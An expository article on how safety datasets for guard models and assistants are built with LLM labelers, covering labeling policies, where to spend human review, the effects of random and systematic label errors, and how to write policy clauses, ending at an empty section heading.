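# Where to Spend Human Review in LLM-Assisted Safety Data Pipelines

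## How safety datasets are built with language models

A safety dataset is a collection of texts, mostly questions people might ask an AI system and answers it might give, each labeled with a term such as "harmful" or "harmless". Developers use these datasets to build and test the safeguards that keep an AI system from helping with crimes such as poisoning or fraud. People once wrote nearly all the labels, but large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write most of them and often the texts too. People check a small part of the result.

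Many of these datasets train safety classifiers, or guard models, which are separate and usually small models that classify prompts or responses as harmful or not. Other datasets train the assistant itself to refuse a request for a nerve agent and still help a chemistry student. The same text can need different labels for these two purposes. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for a local language setting, annotators separated prompts that a filter should block from sensitive ones that the assistant could handle better. Testing either kind of model also requires a dataset whose labels are treated as the correct answers.

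Dataset size explains much of the shift to machine labels. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, lists the training data of 18 such models. Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, was trained on 13,997 examples, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million. The annotator for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) sorted about 600 online comments an hour. At that pace, one pass over 2.8 million items would take about 4,700 hours. Safety prompts are often longer and harder to label, and at a minute each the same pass would take about 47,000 hours.

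### One prompt, from policy to test set

A driver who has left the keys in the car might ask a language model, "How do I open a locked car without the key?", and so might a thief. This made-up prompt illustrates the real stages of building a safety dataset. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes most of these stages for a guard model from Alibaba.

Building a safety dataset starts with a labeling policy, a document that defines each label and settles borderline cases. The schema is the policy's list of labels and of the units they apply to (a prompt, a response, or both together). The Qwen Team's policy has nine categories of harm, including advice on non-violent crimes such as stealing, and three levels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Whoever writes the policy decides whether the locked-car question is harmful as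 it stands or only when the prompt shows an intent to steal.

A few people then label a small set of items by hand, following the policy. Developers use these seed labels to tune, calibrate or train the automatic labeler. If one annotator marks the car question safe and another marks it controversial, the team can choose one label, or it can treat the disagreement as a gap in the policy and rewrite the relevant sentence. Teams can also use seed labels to choose the labeling model. Volunteers labeled a representative subset of the assistant-training data for Apertus, a language model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the team used those labels to compare several classifiers, then labeled the full dataset with the one it chose.

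Most items come from real users, older public datasets, or a model that writes new ones. Older datasets come with existing labels, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) had to filter for consistency because each source had its own implicit safety standard. Generating items lets a team choose what kinds it gets. The Qwen Team asked for pairs that look alike, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The car question might be paired with one about how to open a stranger's car without anyone noticing. At this stage, people decide which kinds of items the set must contain and how many of each.

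The next stage is bulk labeling, in which an LLM labeler, a language model that assigns labels based on the policy, labels the whole collection. The Qwen Team ran several versions of its own models and combined their answers by vote, with a small hand-labeled sample as the reference. People make only a few decisions at this stage, but these affect every item: which models to run, how to word the instruction, and how many votes make an item unsafe.

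Some items then go to a person, and choosing them is called routing. *Safety Sentry* (2026), a project on the actions of AI agents, had two LLMs label every item, and the authors settled their disagreements. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, labeled each item under two wordings of the same policy, reviewed only the items whose two labels differed, and then revised both the policy and the labels. If the wordings "advice on stealing" and "help with theft" gave the car question different labels, a reviewer would check it.

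An audit measures the quality of the whole dataset, including the items nobody reviewed. The team draws a random sample with known selection probabilities and uses human labels on it to estimate the error rate of the full dataset. Depending on the result, the team releases the dataset, relabels part of it, or revisits the policy. Practice varies widely. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a test set labeled by 20 to 30 trained annotators, with random inspections of new labels every day. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 75,254 inputs almost entirely with models. Their main human check was to have one annotator score 82 of the machine-written justifications. They describe this as a check on the automatic evaluator, which is narrower than an audit of the dataset's labels.

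Finally, the item enters a training set or a test set. In a training set, the mix of items matters as well as their labels, so someone has to choose the proportions. In a test set, the main decision is how much to check by hand. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) kept a test case only if a person approved a model's proposed label. Wu and colleagues let three models vote on the labels in TRACE, and sent an item to human experts only when no model on the winning side could quote a passage to support its verdict. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated test generator for AI agents, could run without people, though people validated a sample afterwards.

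### The basic measures

Suppose an LLM labeler has gone through 1,000 prompts, and careful people have labeled the same prompts. The counts below are invented.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model: harmful | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model: harmless | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items the model missed (10 of 50, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flagged (20 of 950, or about 2%). Recall is the share of harmful items it caught (40 of 50, or 80%), and precision is the share of its flags that were right (40 of 60, or 67%). Papers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. The same formulas apply to a finished safety classifier, where false negatives expose users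 to harmful content and false positives block people with ordinary questions.

Plain agreement looks much better, at 97%, because most prompts are harmless and both sides say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95, or 0.896, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71.

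Kappa is hard to interpret without the class balance, because nearly equal rates of agreement can produce very different kappas. In the Digital Services Act study, two annotators looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but kappa was only 0.69. When Shang and colleagues had 100 of their test cases reviewed blind, the reviews matched the reference labels on 98, and kappa was 0.96. Their test set was half violations and half compliant cases, so chance agreement was about 0.5. Attacks were rare in the comments, and the published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.87. Kazemi Rad and colleagues, whose data was also heavily imbalanced, instead reported Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that does not fall toward zero just because one label is much more common.

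Real traffic is even more imbalanced. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts sampled at OpenAI, or 40 in 100,000. A labeler that marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time but miss all 40. A classifier that caught all 40 with a 1% false positive rate would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, giving it a precision of about 4%.

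### From crowd workers to language models

Ten years ago, one way to label at scale was to have crowd workers label a sample and train a classifier on their labels. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label 63 million comments. By their measures, the classifier did as well as three crowd workers combined.

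*Data Programming* (2016) proposed that experts write rules instead of labels, a form of weak supervision. Each rule is a short program that labels some of the items, often badly. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter in which one rule returns "spam" if an email contains a link or asks for a money transfer, and another returns "not spam" if the sender is in the contact list. Software estimates how much to trust each rule from how the rules agree and disagree, then combines their outputs. In a user study in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), experts built models 2.8 times faster this way than by hand labeling. According to the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), a larger volume of labels may make up for their lower quality.

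Researchers building safety datasets first used language models to write examples. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce examples of rare harms, but relied on human annotators for labels, giving them detailed instructions and holding regular sessions to go over hard cases. When they also generated twice as many examples as their labeled set contained and took each label, unchecked, from the prompt that had produced the text, the classifier got worse.

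Later models could apply a written policy well enough to do the labeling too, and the written rules became central to building the datasets. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated their training data from a constitution, a set of natural-language rules listing permitted and restricted content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to an open guard model, with 46 policies and 1,259,451 records. Written rules are also used to generate training data for assistants. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a single model, Claude Opus 5, generated, rewrote and scored a corpus based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

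The pipeline in *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), built at the Chinese company Ant Group, is a good example of current practice. The researchers started with 1,918,565 items from existing safety data and had the model GLM-5.1 relabel each one. They kept the items whose new label matched the old one and had GLM-5.1 label the rest three more times. If all three runs agreed on a correction, a human expert confirmed it or threw the item out; if they split, the item was labeled "Borderline". That left 1,121,574 items, which balancing reduced to 811,897. Having experts review the proposed corrections is sensible, but they never saw items that the original dataset and GLM-5.1 had mislabeled in the same way.

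### What an hour of human work buys

A team with a fixed number of human hours could spend them on the policy, the seed labels, the review queue, the audit or the test set. It can compare these options by their leverage, which is how much one hour of human work at a given stage reduces downstream error, with more serious errors counting for more.

leverage = (cost of errors before − cost of errors after) ÷ hours spent

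cost of errors = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

"Downstream" means in the finished product, when real users interact with the classifier or the assistant. Someone has to judge how serious each kind of error is, because missing a request for bomb instructions and blocking a question about cake are not equally serious.

Counting the wrong labels a reviewer corrects in an hour would be much easier than measuring leverage, but the count can be misleading. Suppose the table above describes a finished classifier, with 10 misses and 20 false alarms, and a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10. The weighted total is 120. One reviewer corrects 60 labels in an hour, nearly all on easy items that the classifier already handled well, and after retraining the false alarms fall from 20 to 18, so the leverage is 2. A colleague corrects no labels by hand and spends the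 hour rewriting one sentence of the policy, on locked cars and similar requests. The LLM labeler then relabels those items, and misses fall from 10 to 7, so the leverage is 30.

Those numbers are invented, but published results also show that the amount of labeling work can be a poor guide to its effect. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples, without changing any labels, led its classifier to move some borderline items from unsafe to safe. Liu and colleagues varied which training examples came with written-out reasoning. Including reasoning on every example gave the worst result, lowering the average F1 score from 0.856 to 0.828. With reasoning on a random half, the score was 0.840, and when they made sure that all the Borderline items had it, about 5.5% of the corpus, the score rose to 0.860. A model wrote the reasoning, so this is only indirect evidence about the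 effect of human hours.

The count also fails for test sets, because correcting a test label doesn't change the classifier but can change which classifier a company releases.

To measure leverage directly, a team would have to train the classifier with and without the extra human work, then compare the two versions on test labels it has good reason to trust. One hour of work will rarely change a score by more than the noise between training runs, so the comparison probably needs blocks of tens or hundreds of hours.

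## How an error at one stage spreads to the next

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can train very different classifiers. Suppose an LLM labeler gets 3% of its labels wrong. If the errors occur independently across all kinds of prompts, they are random, and more data reduces their effect. If the labeler instead mislabels every question about locked cars and nothing else, and those questions make up 3% of the prompts, the error is systematic. More data doesn't reduce its effect, because the labeler gets the new questions about locked cars wrong too.

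Most real errors lie somewhere in between. A labeler might be wrong on 30% of locked-car questions and 1% of everything else. A classifier trained on many similar prompts tends to learn the label that most of them have, so a 30% error rate is tolerable because most locked-car questions still have the right label. At 70%, the classifier would learn the wrong label, and a bigger dataset would make it more confident in that label.

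### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird worked out the cost of purely random errors in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof. Imagine a dataset with two classes, harmful and harmless, in which each label has flipped with probability r. A classifier with a true error rate of e will disagree with a label in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − r)e, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which happens with probability r(1 − e). Adding these gives

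disagreement = (1 − r)e + r(1 − e) = r + e(1 − 2r)

If r is 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, and one with a 5% error rate disagrees with 23%. The better classifier still looks better, so it still makes sense to pick the one that disagrees least. But the gap between them has shrunk from 5 points to 3, and smaller gaps take more data to detect. Random flips shrink every such gap by a factor of 1 − 2r, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of the shrinkage:

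sample penalty ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − 2r)²

A classifier needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% of them have been flipped, 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 20%, for example, a million labels are about as useful for training as 360,000 clean ones. At 50% the labels are random, so adding more of them doesn't help.

The proof assumes that flips are independent of each other and of the text, that both classes have the same flip rate, and that training could produce a perfectly accurate classifier. It also assumes that training finds the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Safety data rarely meet these conditions. For example, a labeler that misses 10% of harmful prompts will usually flag far fewer than 10% of harmless ones. The formula is best used as a rough guide.

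Diochnos also covers Massart noise, in which each item has its own flip rate, for example when some prompts are harder to label than others. Learning is still possible in principle if every item's rate stays below one half. A wrong rule breaks that condition because the flip rate for the items it covers is 100%.

### Why more data can't fix a wrong rule

Suppose one team wants to permit questions about opening a locked car, but its policy doesn't mention them and its labeler flags them all. Another team wants to forbid these questions, and its labeler follows its policy perfectly. The two teams end up with identical datasets. Nothing in the data distinguishes what the two teams wanted, so any training method will give at least one of them the wrong classifier.

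Kearns and Li used this kind of argument, which Diochnos retells, to study an adversary who can sometimes replace both the text and the label of a training example. They constructed two situations that have different right answers but produce exactly the same data. A learner that must get its error rate below 5% can therefore fail once the adversary controls about 4.8% of the examples, however many examples there are.

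The two teams differ only in what they want, which isn't in the data, so someone has to write it down. Running the labeler five times and taking a vote would remove some of its random errors, but all five runs would flag the locked-car question.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of error in data written by a language model. They trained Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a text and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. They used 2,818 training items and 1,065 test items, and corrupted about 20% of the training labels in two ways. Replacing them with other options at random lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%. Replacing them with the options Laya already tended to confuse with the correct ones lowered it to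 79.4%. This second kind of error might, for example, label a block of questions about logging in as questions about passwords.

Khan and Misri also estimated that the randomly corrupted dataset did as well as a clean one 39% of its size, and the dataset with confusable labels did as well as a clean one 16% of its size. The formula gives 36% for random flips, but the match is partly luck, since most of the questions had more than two options and each result comes from a single training run. They also used the test items to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference between the two datasets. However, about 80% of the labels for each option were still correct in both runs, so a rule that mislabeled every login question would presumably do more damage.

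Small amounts of random error may hardly matter. With 10% of the labels replaced at random, Laya lost 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, though the true loss could be as large as 1.7 points.

Language models' errors are probably more often systematic, but the evidence is thin. Khan and Misri had a model from a different family label the test items, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the model chose the confusable option, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A stricter count gave 11.

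Khan and Misri had already filtered their data. A second labeling pass picked an answer for each item without seeing the intended one, and they kept only the items where the two answers matched. They point out that this filter can't remove an error that both passes make.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar contrast for an older language model, BERT, trained to sort news by topic. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10% when the researchers made 70% of the labels wrong at random. On news in Hausa, where simple rules had produced the labels and about half were wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35%. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to find texts about Africa. The Hausa dataset also had only 2,045 training texts, compared with 108,000 in the other dataset, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

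Zhu and colleagues did find a likely mechanism, though. Nothing in a text predicts a random labeling error, so BERT learned the randomly wrong labels slowly, and they stood out during training because its predictions kept failing to match them. Errors made by a labeling rule follow from the words in the text, so BERT learned them about as fast as the correct labels, which made them much harder to detect.

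Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, got a different result when they fine-tuned a model to detect answers that their source documents don't support. Its F1 score was 0.663 with clean training labels, 0.631 with random label flips, and between 0.632 and 0.643 with labels from dissenting annotators or an LLM, whose errors are more structured. In their introduction, they describe structured errors as more harmful than random ones, but they found no significant difference between the two in this experiment. The detector wasn't very good even with clean labels, so the comparison may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

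### Errors in preference data

Developers also train assistants on preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one. A flipped label trains the assistant to prefer the worse answer, such as a refusal where help was appropriate. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Random label flips do gradual damage here too. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares DPO-trained models with the same models before DPO. In one set of runs, the trained model won 85.4% of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.8% with 40%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the flips did no harm. Ordinary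 DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%.

These errors can be corrected fairly well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2r, the same factor as before. This correction requires an estimate of r. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead gives less weight to pairs whose labels look unreliable. With 30% of the labels flipped, its method won 55.1% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on clean labels.

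A correction built for random label errors can backfire when the errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preference data and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. They flipped labels at random in some runs, and in others they chose which labels to flip by answer length, so that the data favored shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels by length, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Dr.DPO does much better with random flips. In the runs from *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* with 40% of the labels flipped, it won 81.6% of comparisons, against 69.8% for ordinary DPO.

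Some systematic errors do little harm, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes training reward models, which score answers, on ratings of how much better one answer is than another, instead of only which one is better. Shifting the ratings systematically had almost no effect on accuracy, while random errors steadily reduced it, probably because a uniform shift usually leaves the better answer ahead. Similarly, a safety labeler that scores every prompt slightly too high does little damage if the scores are used only to rank prompts. But if every prompt above a cutoff is treated as harmful, the same shift mislabels prompts that should have scored just below it.

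### A million prompts

In a larger invented example, a team has 1,000,000 prompts, of which 20,000 are harmful. Its LLM labeler catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 18,000 prompts correctly and 9,800 wrongly, and misses 2,000 harmful ones.

Now suppose 30,000 of the harmless prompts are borderline questions like the one about the locked car. The team would permit them, but its policy doesn't cover them, and the labeler flags every one. The labeler still wrongly flags 1% of the other 950,000 harmless prompts, or 9,500.

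| | No policy gap | With the policy gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| False flags | 9,800 | 39,500 |
| Misses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All flagged prompts | 27,800 | 57,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 31% |
| Share of all labels that are right | 98.8% | 95.9% |

Overall accuracy, in the last row, barely changes, so a team that looked only at that figure might not notice the problem. Checking the flags would show that more than two thirds of them were wrong.

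A classifier trained on these labels could recover from many of the 9,500 scattered false flags, because most similar prompts have the right label. It might also recover from some of the 2,000 misses, if they are scattered too. But it would learn to flag the 30,000 borderline prompts, and ten million prompts of the same mix would contain 300,000 like them.

One ruling can correct nearly all of the 30,000 labels. The team adds a sentence to the policy, such as "Questions about opening a car are permitted unless the user shows an intent to steal", and runs the labeler again. If the labeler then makes its usual 1% of mistakes on these prompts, 300 labels will still be wrong. Correcting all 30,000 by hand at a minute each would take 500 hours, and reviewers would already need to know the ruling. Without it, they might flag the same prompts the labeler did. Discovering the gap in the policy is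 harder than fixing it, and requires testing the policy before the bulk labeling starts.

### An error that nobody revisits

A pipeline's design can also keep later stages from correcting an error. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a small guard model that classifies a text as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. They trained it on WildGuardTrain, an existing dataset that had safe and unsafe labels but lacked the harm categories they wanted. They asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of 14 categories for each item labeled unsafe. Every item labeled safe became "benign" without a model looking at it again.

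Marking items labeled "safe" as "benign" without sending them to GPT-4.1 saves a lot of money, since most safe items have no harm category to find. But a harmful item mislabeled "safe" also never reaches GPT-4.1, and it ends up with two wrong labels that appear to confirm each other. When a harmless item is mislabeled "unsafe", GPT-4.1 receives the text along with that label and must choose among 14 kinds of harm, none of which is "benign". It can pick "other", but the instructions don't give it a way to reject the first label.

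In the million-prompt example, this design would send 57,500 prompts to the second model and skip the other 942,500, including all 2,000 misses. The second model would assign a type of harm to each of the 39,500 false flags, and a reader might easily take that label as a sign that the flag had been checked.

The extra labels also affect GLiGuard's final decisions. By default, it calls a prompt unsafe if either its safety prediction or its predicted harm category indicates harm, so the category can add a flag but never remove one. This rule raised the average F1 score across five sets of test prompts from 87.0 to 87.7, but lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 73.0 to 69.0. Zaratiana and colleagues didn't test how much of that drop came from wrong training labels, and the rule would produce extra false alarms even if every training label were correct.

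The source of the first labels therefore matters. Zaratiana and colleagues describe them as human annotations, but according to *WildGuard*, the paper that introduced the dataset, only the separate test set had human labels throughout, with three annotators for each item. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated most of the 86,759 training items with language models. They had GPT-4 label items built from the generated responses, and recategorized those whose labels didn't match what the generator was supposed to produce. OpenAI's moderation service labeled 1,888 prompts from real users. About 11% of the items were prompts that annotators had written for older datasets.

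People checked a sample of 500 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 92% of its labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. If the 82% rate holds for all 35,642 generated prompt-response pairs, people would disagree with GPT-4's harmful-response label on about 6,400 of them. Not all of these would be GPT-4's mistakes, since annotators also often disagreed with each other about harmful responses.

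A developer who relied on the GLiGuard paper would believe that people had labeled the data, which mostly came from models. The developer might then skip a check that the data needed and repeat the mistaken description in the next paper. Anyone who reuses a safety dataset should look up how its creators made the labels instead of relying on a later summary.

### When errors cancel, persist or grow

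With enough data, random errors in training data largely cancel out, but random errors in test data still distort the measured error rate. By the formula above, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have one of 23% if 20% of the test labels are flipped at random. A bigger test set would only make the estimate of that 23% more precise. The classifiers should still rank in the same order, so the test could still help a team choose between them.

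Systematic errors in test data can make a classifier look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that was an LLM prompted with a few worked examples. Its F1 score was 0.692 against clean human labels, 0.613 when they flipped 15% of the labels at random, and 0.929 against labels from an LLM. The detector and the LLM labeler probably made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a correct answer.

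A policy gap can also persist through every stage. If the people who write the seed labels also assume that the locked-car question is harmful, those labels will confirm the labeler's error. A second model given the same policy will probably agree with the first, so a system that sends disagreements to reviewers won't select the question. Auditors who use that policy may approve the label too. The agreement at each stage looks like evidence of quality, but it all comes from one sentence missing from the policy. An auditor who asks whether the team would want to block the prompt has a better chance of noticing the gap.

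Errors make up a larger share of the data when a pipeline selects the items that contain them. In the example, the borderline prompts are 3% of the whole collection but 52% of the flagged prompts. If the team generates 100,000 new "harmful" examples modeled on randomly chosen flagged prompts, about 52,000 will be variations on questions the team wanted to permit, and about 17,000 more will come from the scattered false flags.

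Errors can also grow when a trained classifier labels the next round of data. Suppose each new classifier fails to learn the least typical tenth of the prompts labeled harmful in its training data. The LLM labeler caught 18,000 of the 20,000 harmful prompts. On similar data, the first classifier would catch 16,200 and its successor 14,580, so coverage would fall from 90% to 73% in two rounds. The loss compounds when the misses concentrate on unusual kinds of harm, because no correctly labeled examples of those kinds remain. Random misses wouldn't build up this way, because each new classifier could learn the right answer from similar prompts.

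Experiments on mathematical reasoning give some idea of what happens when a model learns from its own mistakes. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 800 problems by rewarding answers that matched an answer key with errors in it. The errors were either answers the model would almost never give or wrong answers it had produced itself. With errors in 10% of the key, the model averaged 44.5 on six tests when the errors were unlike its own and 38.2 when they were its own. The difference was less than two points with errors in 30% to 70% of the key, but at 90% the scores were 36.2 and 21.7. The model had scored 24.8 before training, so rewarding it for its own mistakes at that level made it worse.

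The same researchers also found a way for the model to repair part of the key. They replaced an answer only when the model's most common answer had stayed consistent and was becoming more common during training. When half the key contained errors that matched the model's own mistakes, this raised the average from 35.5 to 41.9. The correct half of the key helped the model improve enough to find the errors. Among methods that did not use the key, the best reached 36.9, but three that rewarded the model for being confident ended between 17.3 and 20.6, below the model's starting average.

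Safety labels are harder to repair this way. A model that gets better at mathematics is more likely to find the right answer to a problem with a wrong key, but whether to permit the locked-car question depends on what the team wants, which a model can't learn just by getting better at classification. A team that lets its classifier label new data needs people to label some of the data in each round without seeing the classifier's answers, including some prompts the classifier didn't flag.

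## Writing and testing the labeling policy

In the million-prompt example, one missing sentence about locked cars produced 30,000 wrong labels. A team can find many such gaps before bulk labeling by giving a draft policy to language models from several vendors and studying the items they label differently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe this procedure in detail. Both work at Cisco, which sells AI safeguards. In outline, the team would:

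1. Choose the unit to label: a prompt, a response or a whole conversation.
2. Write down what an item must contain to get each label, and what doesn't count.
3. Have models from different vendors label real traffic under the draft.
4. Trace each disagreement to the clause behind it.
5. Have a person decide the case and write the decision into the policy.
6. Run the models again to check that the new clause works and hasn't broken an old one.

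### One rule or many opinions

The team first has to decide whether it wants its labelers to agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labeling. In prescriptive labeling, everyone applies the same written rule, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. In descriptive labeling, people give their own opinions, and a disagreement may just reflect differences between those people.

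In one study, researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two labelers, was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, about the same as the group with no definition. Many public lists of harm categories define each category in a sentence or two, so people who label with them probably fill in the rest from their own views.

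The case for descriptive labeling is that people's views of harm vary with who they are. Röttger and colleagues cite research finding that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A single rule hides such differences, and the people whose views it overrides may be the ones the content targets. If a small team at a company writes the rule, the team's blind spots end up in every label, and a high kappa makes the labels look objective.

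Defenders of prescriptive labeling can reply that a classifier has to either block a post or not, so it will enforce somebody's view either way, and a written rule at least lets outsiders see that view and object to it. Descriptive labeling is also expensive. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people for only 15 examples. Without a right answer, it's also hard to tell a minority opinion from a careless rating.

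Writing a view down doesn't make it fair, though, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines always leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment. The prescriptive approach still seems better for a safety classifier, because the classifier has to behave consistently. Descriptive labels are most useful earlier, while the team is deciding what the rule should be. For example, a team unsure whether to permit a slur quoted from a song could ask 50 people, including some whom the slur targets, before writing the clause.

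### Choosing what to label

A harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts from existing datasets to seven open-weight models. A judge model then labeled whether each of the 41,944 responses complied with a malicious request. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious in their original datasets, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful.

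Two people also labeled 1,050 of the responses. They and the judge model agreed much more with each other (kappa 0.66 to 0.83) than with the original prompt labels (0.17 to 0.27). Whether a prompt drew a harmful response also depended heavily on which model answered. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so with exactly one model and only 18 with all seven.

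These kappas exaggerate the difference between a harmful prompt and a harmful conversation. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious labels came from a dataset of harmful requests. The rest came from datasets of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions, and an injection can ask for something harmless. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from "malicious" having two meanings. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) dealt with a similar problem in eight datasets for image generators, whose creators had used terms such as "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably. The review set aside the original labels and recategorized the prompts under one taxonomy.

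The right unit to label depends on where the classifier will run. A filter that runs before the assistant answers can only use the prompt, so it needs prompt labels. A monitor that checks the answer needs response labels, but it may not need the whole response. In tests by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, classifiers given about a third of each response did nearly as well as those given all of it.

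Berlin and Swanda give each conversation two labels per category. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. With car theft as the category, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | A user asks how to steal a neighbor's car, and the assistant explains. | A user asks how to steal a neighbor's car, and the assistant refuses. |
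| **No harmful intent** | A user asks for a summary of a web page, which turns out to be a guide to stealing cars. | A user has locked the keys in the car, and the assistant suggests a locksmith. |

A consumer chatbot might only need to block the left column. A company's security team might want a record of the whole top row, including users the assistant refused. If the dataset has only one label for each conversation, neither can get what it needs without relabeling. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations instead of single messages because a user can work up to a harmful request over several turns.

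### Writing clauses that settle cases

Berlin and Swanda write a separate constitution for each category, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. It tells the labeler to flag a conversation only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behavior, which means behavior that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. Each element has exclusions. For example, an AI system isn't a real target, and criticism isn't hostile personal intent. The document also covers the borders with neighboring categories, gives worked examples with reasons, and records a decision on every edge case the team has investigated. Berlin and Swanda didn't test which of these parts matter most.

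A clause for the locked-car question could follow the same pattern:

> Flag a request for a way to open a vehicle if the user states or clearly implies that the owner has not agreed. Do not flag questions about the user's own vehicle, questions about how locks work, or fiction.

The exclusions matter as much as the first sentence. When given only a paragraph, the models in Berlin and Swanda's tests disagreed about fiction with no real target, hostility toward the AI system, and security questions with both good and bad uses. Explicit exclusions settled many of those cases.

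A company with an existing product probably has several labeling policies already. For harassment, Berlin and Swanda started with a public description, a workbook for human reviewers, and a prompt in the code. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's job performance counts as harassment, and someone had to settle those questions to merge the documents.

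When a policy changes often, separating facts from rules can save relabeling. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, annotators record visible facts, such as a license plate or the text of a scam, and a short program applies the policy to those facts. When the policy changes, the program can work out new labels from the old facts. A text dataset could record whether a user asks how to open a car, claims to own it, or wants to avoid notice. The method only works if the recorded facts include those the new policy depends on.

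### Using disagreement to find gaps

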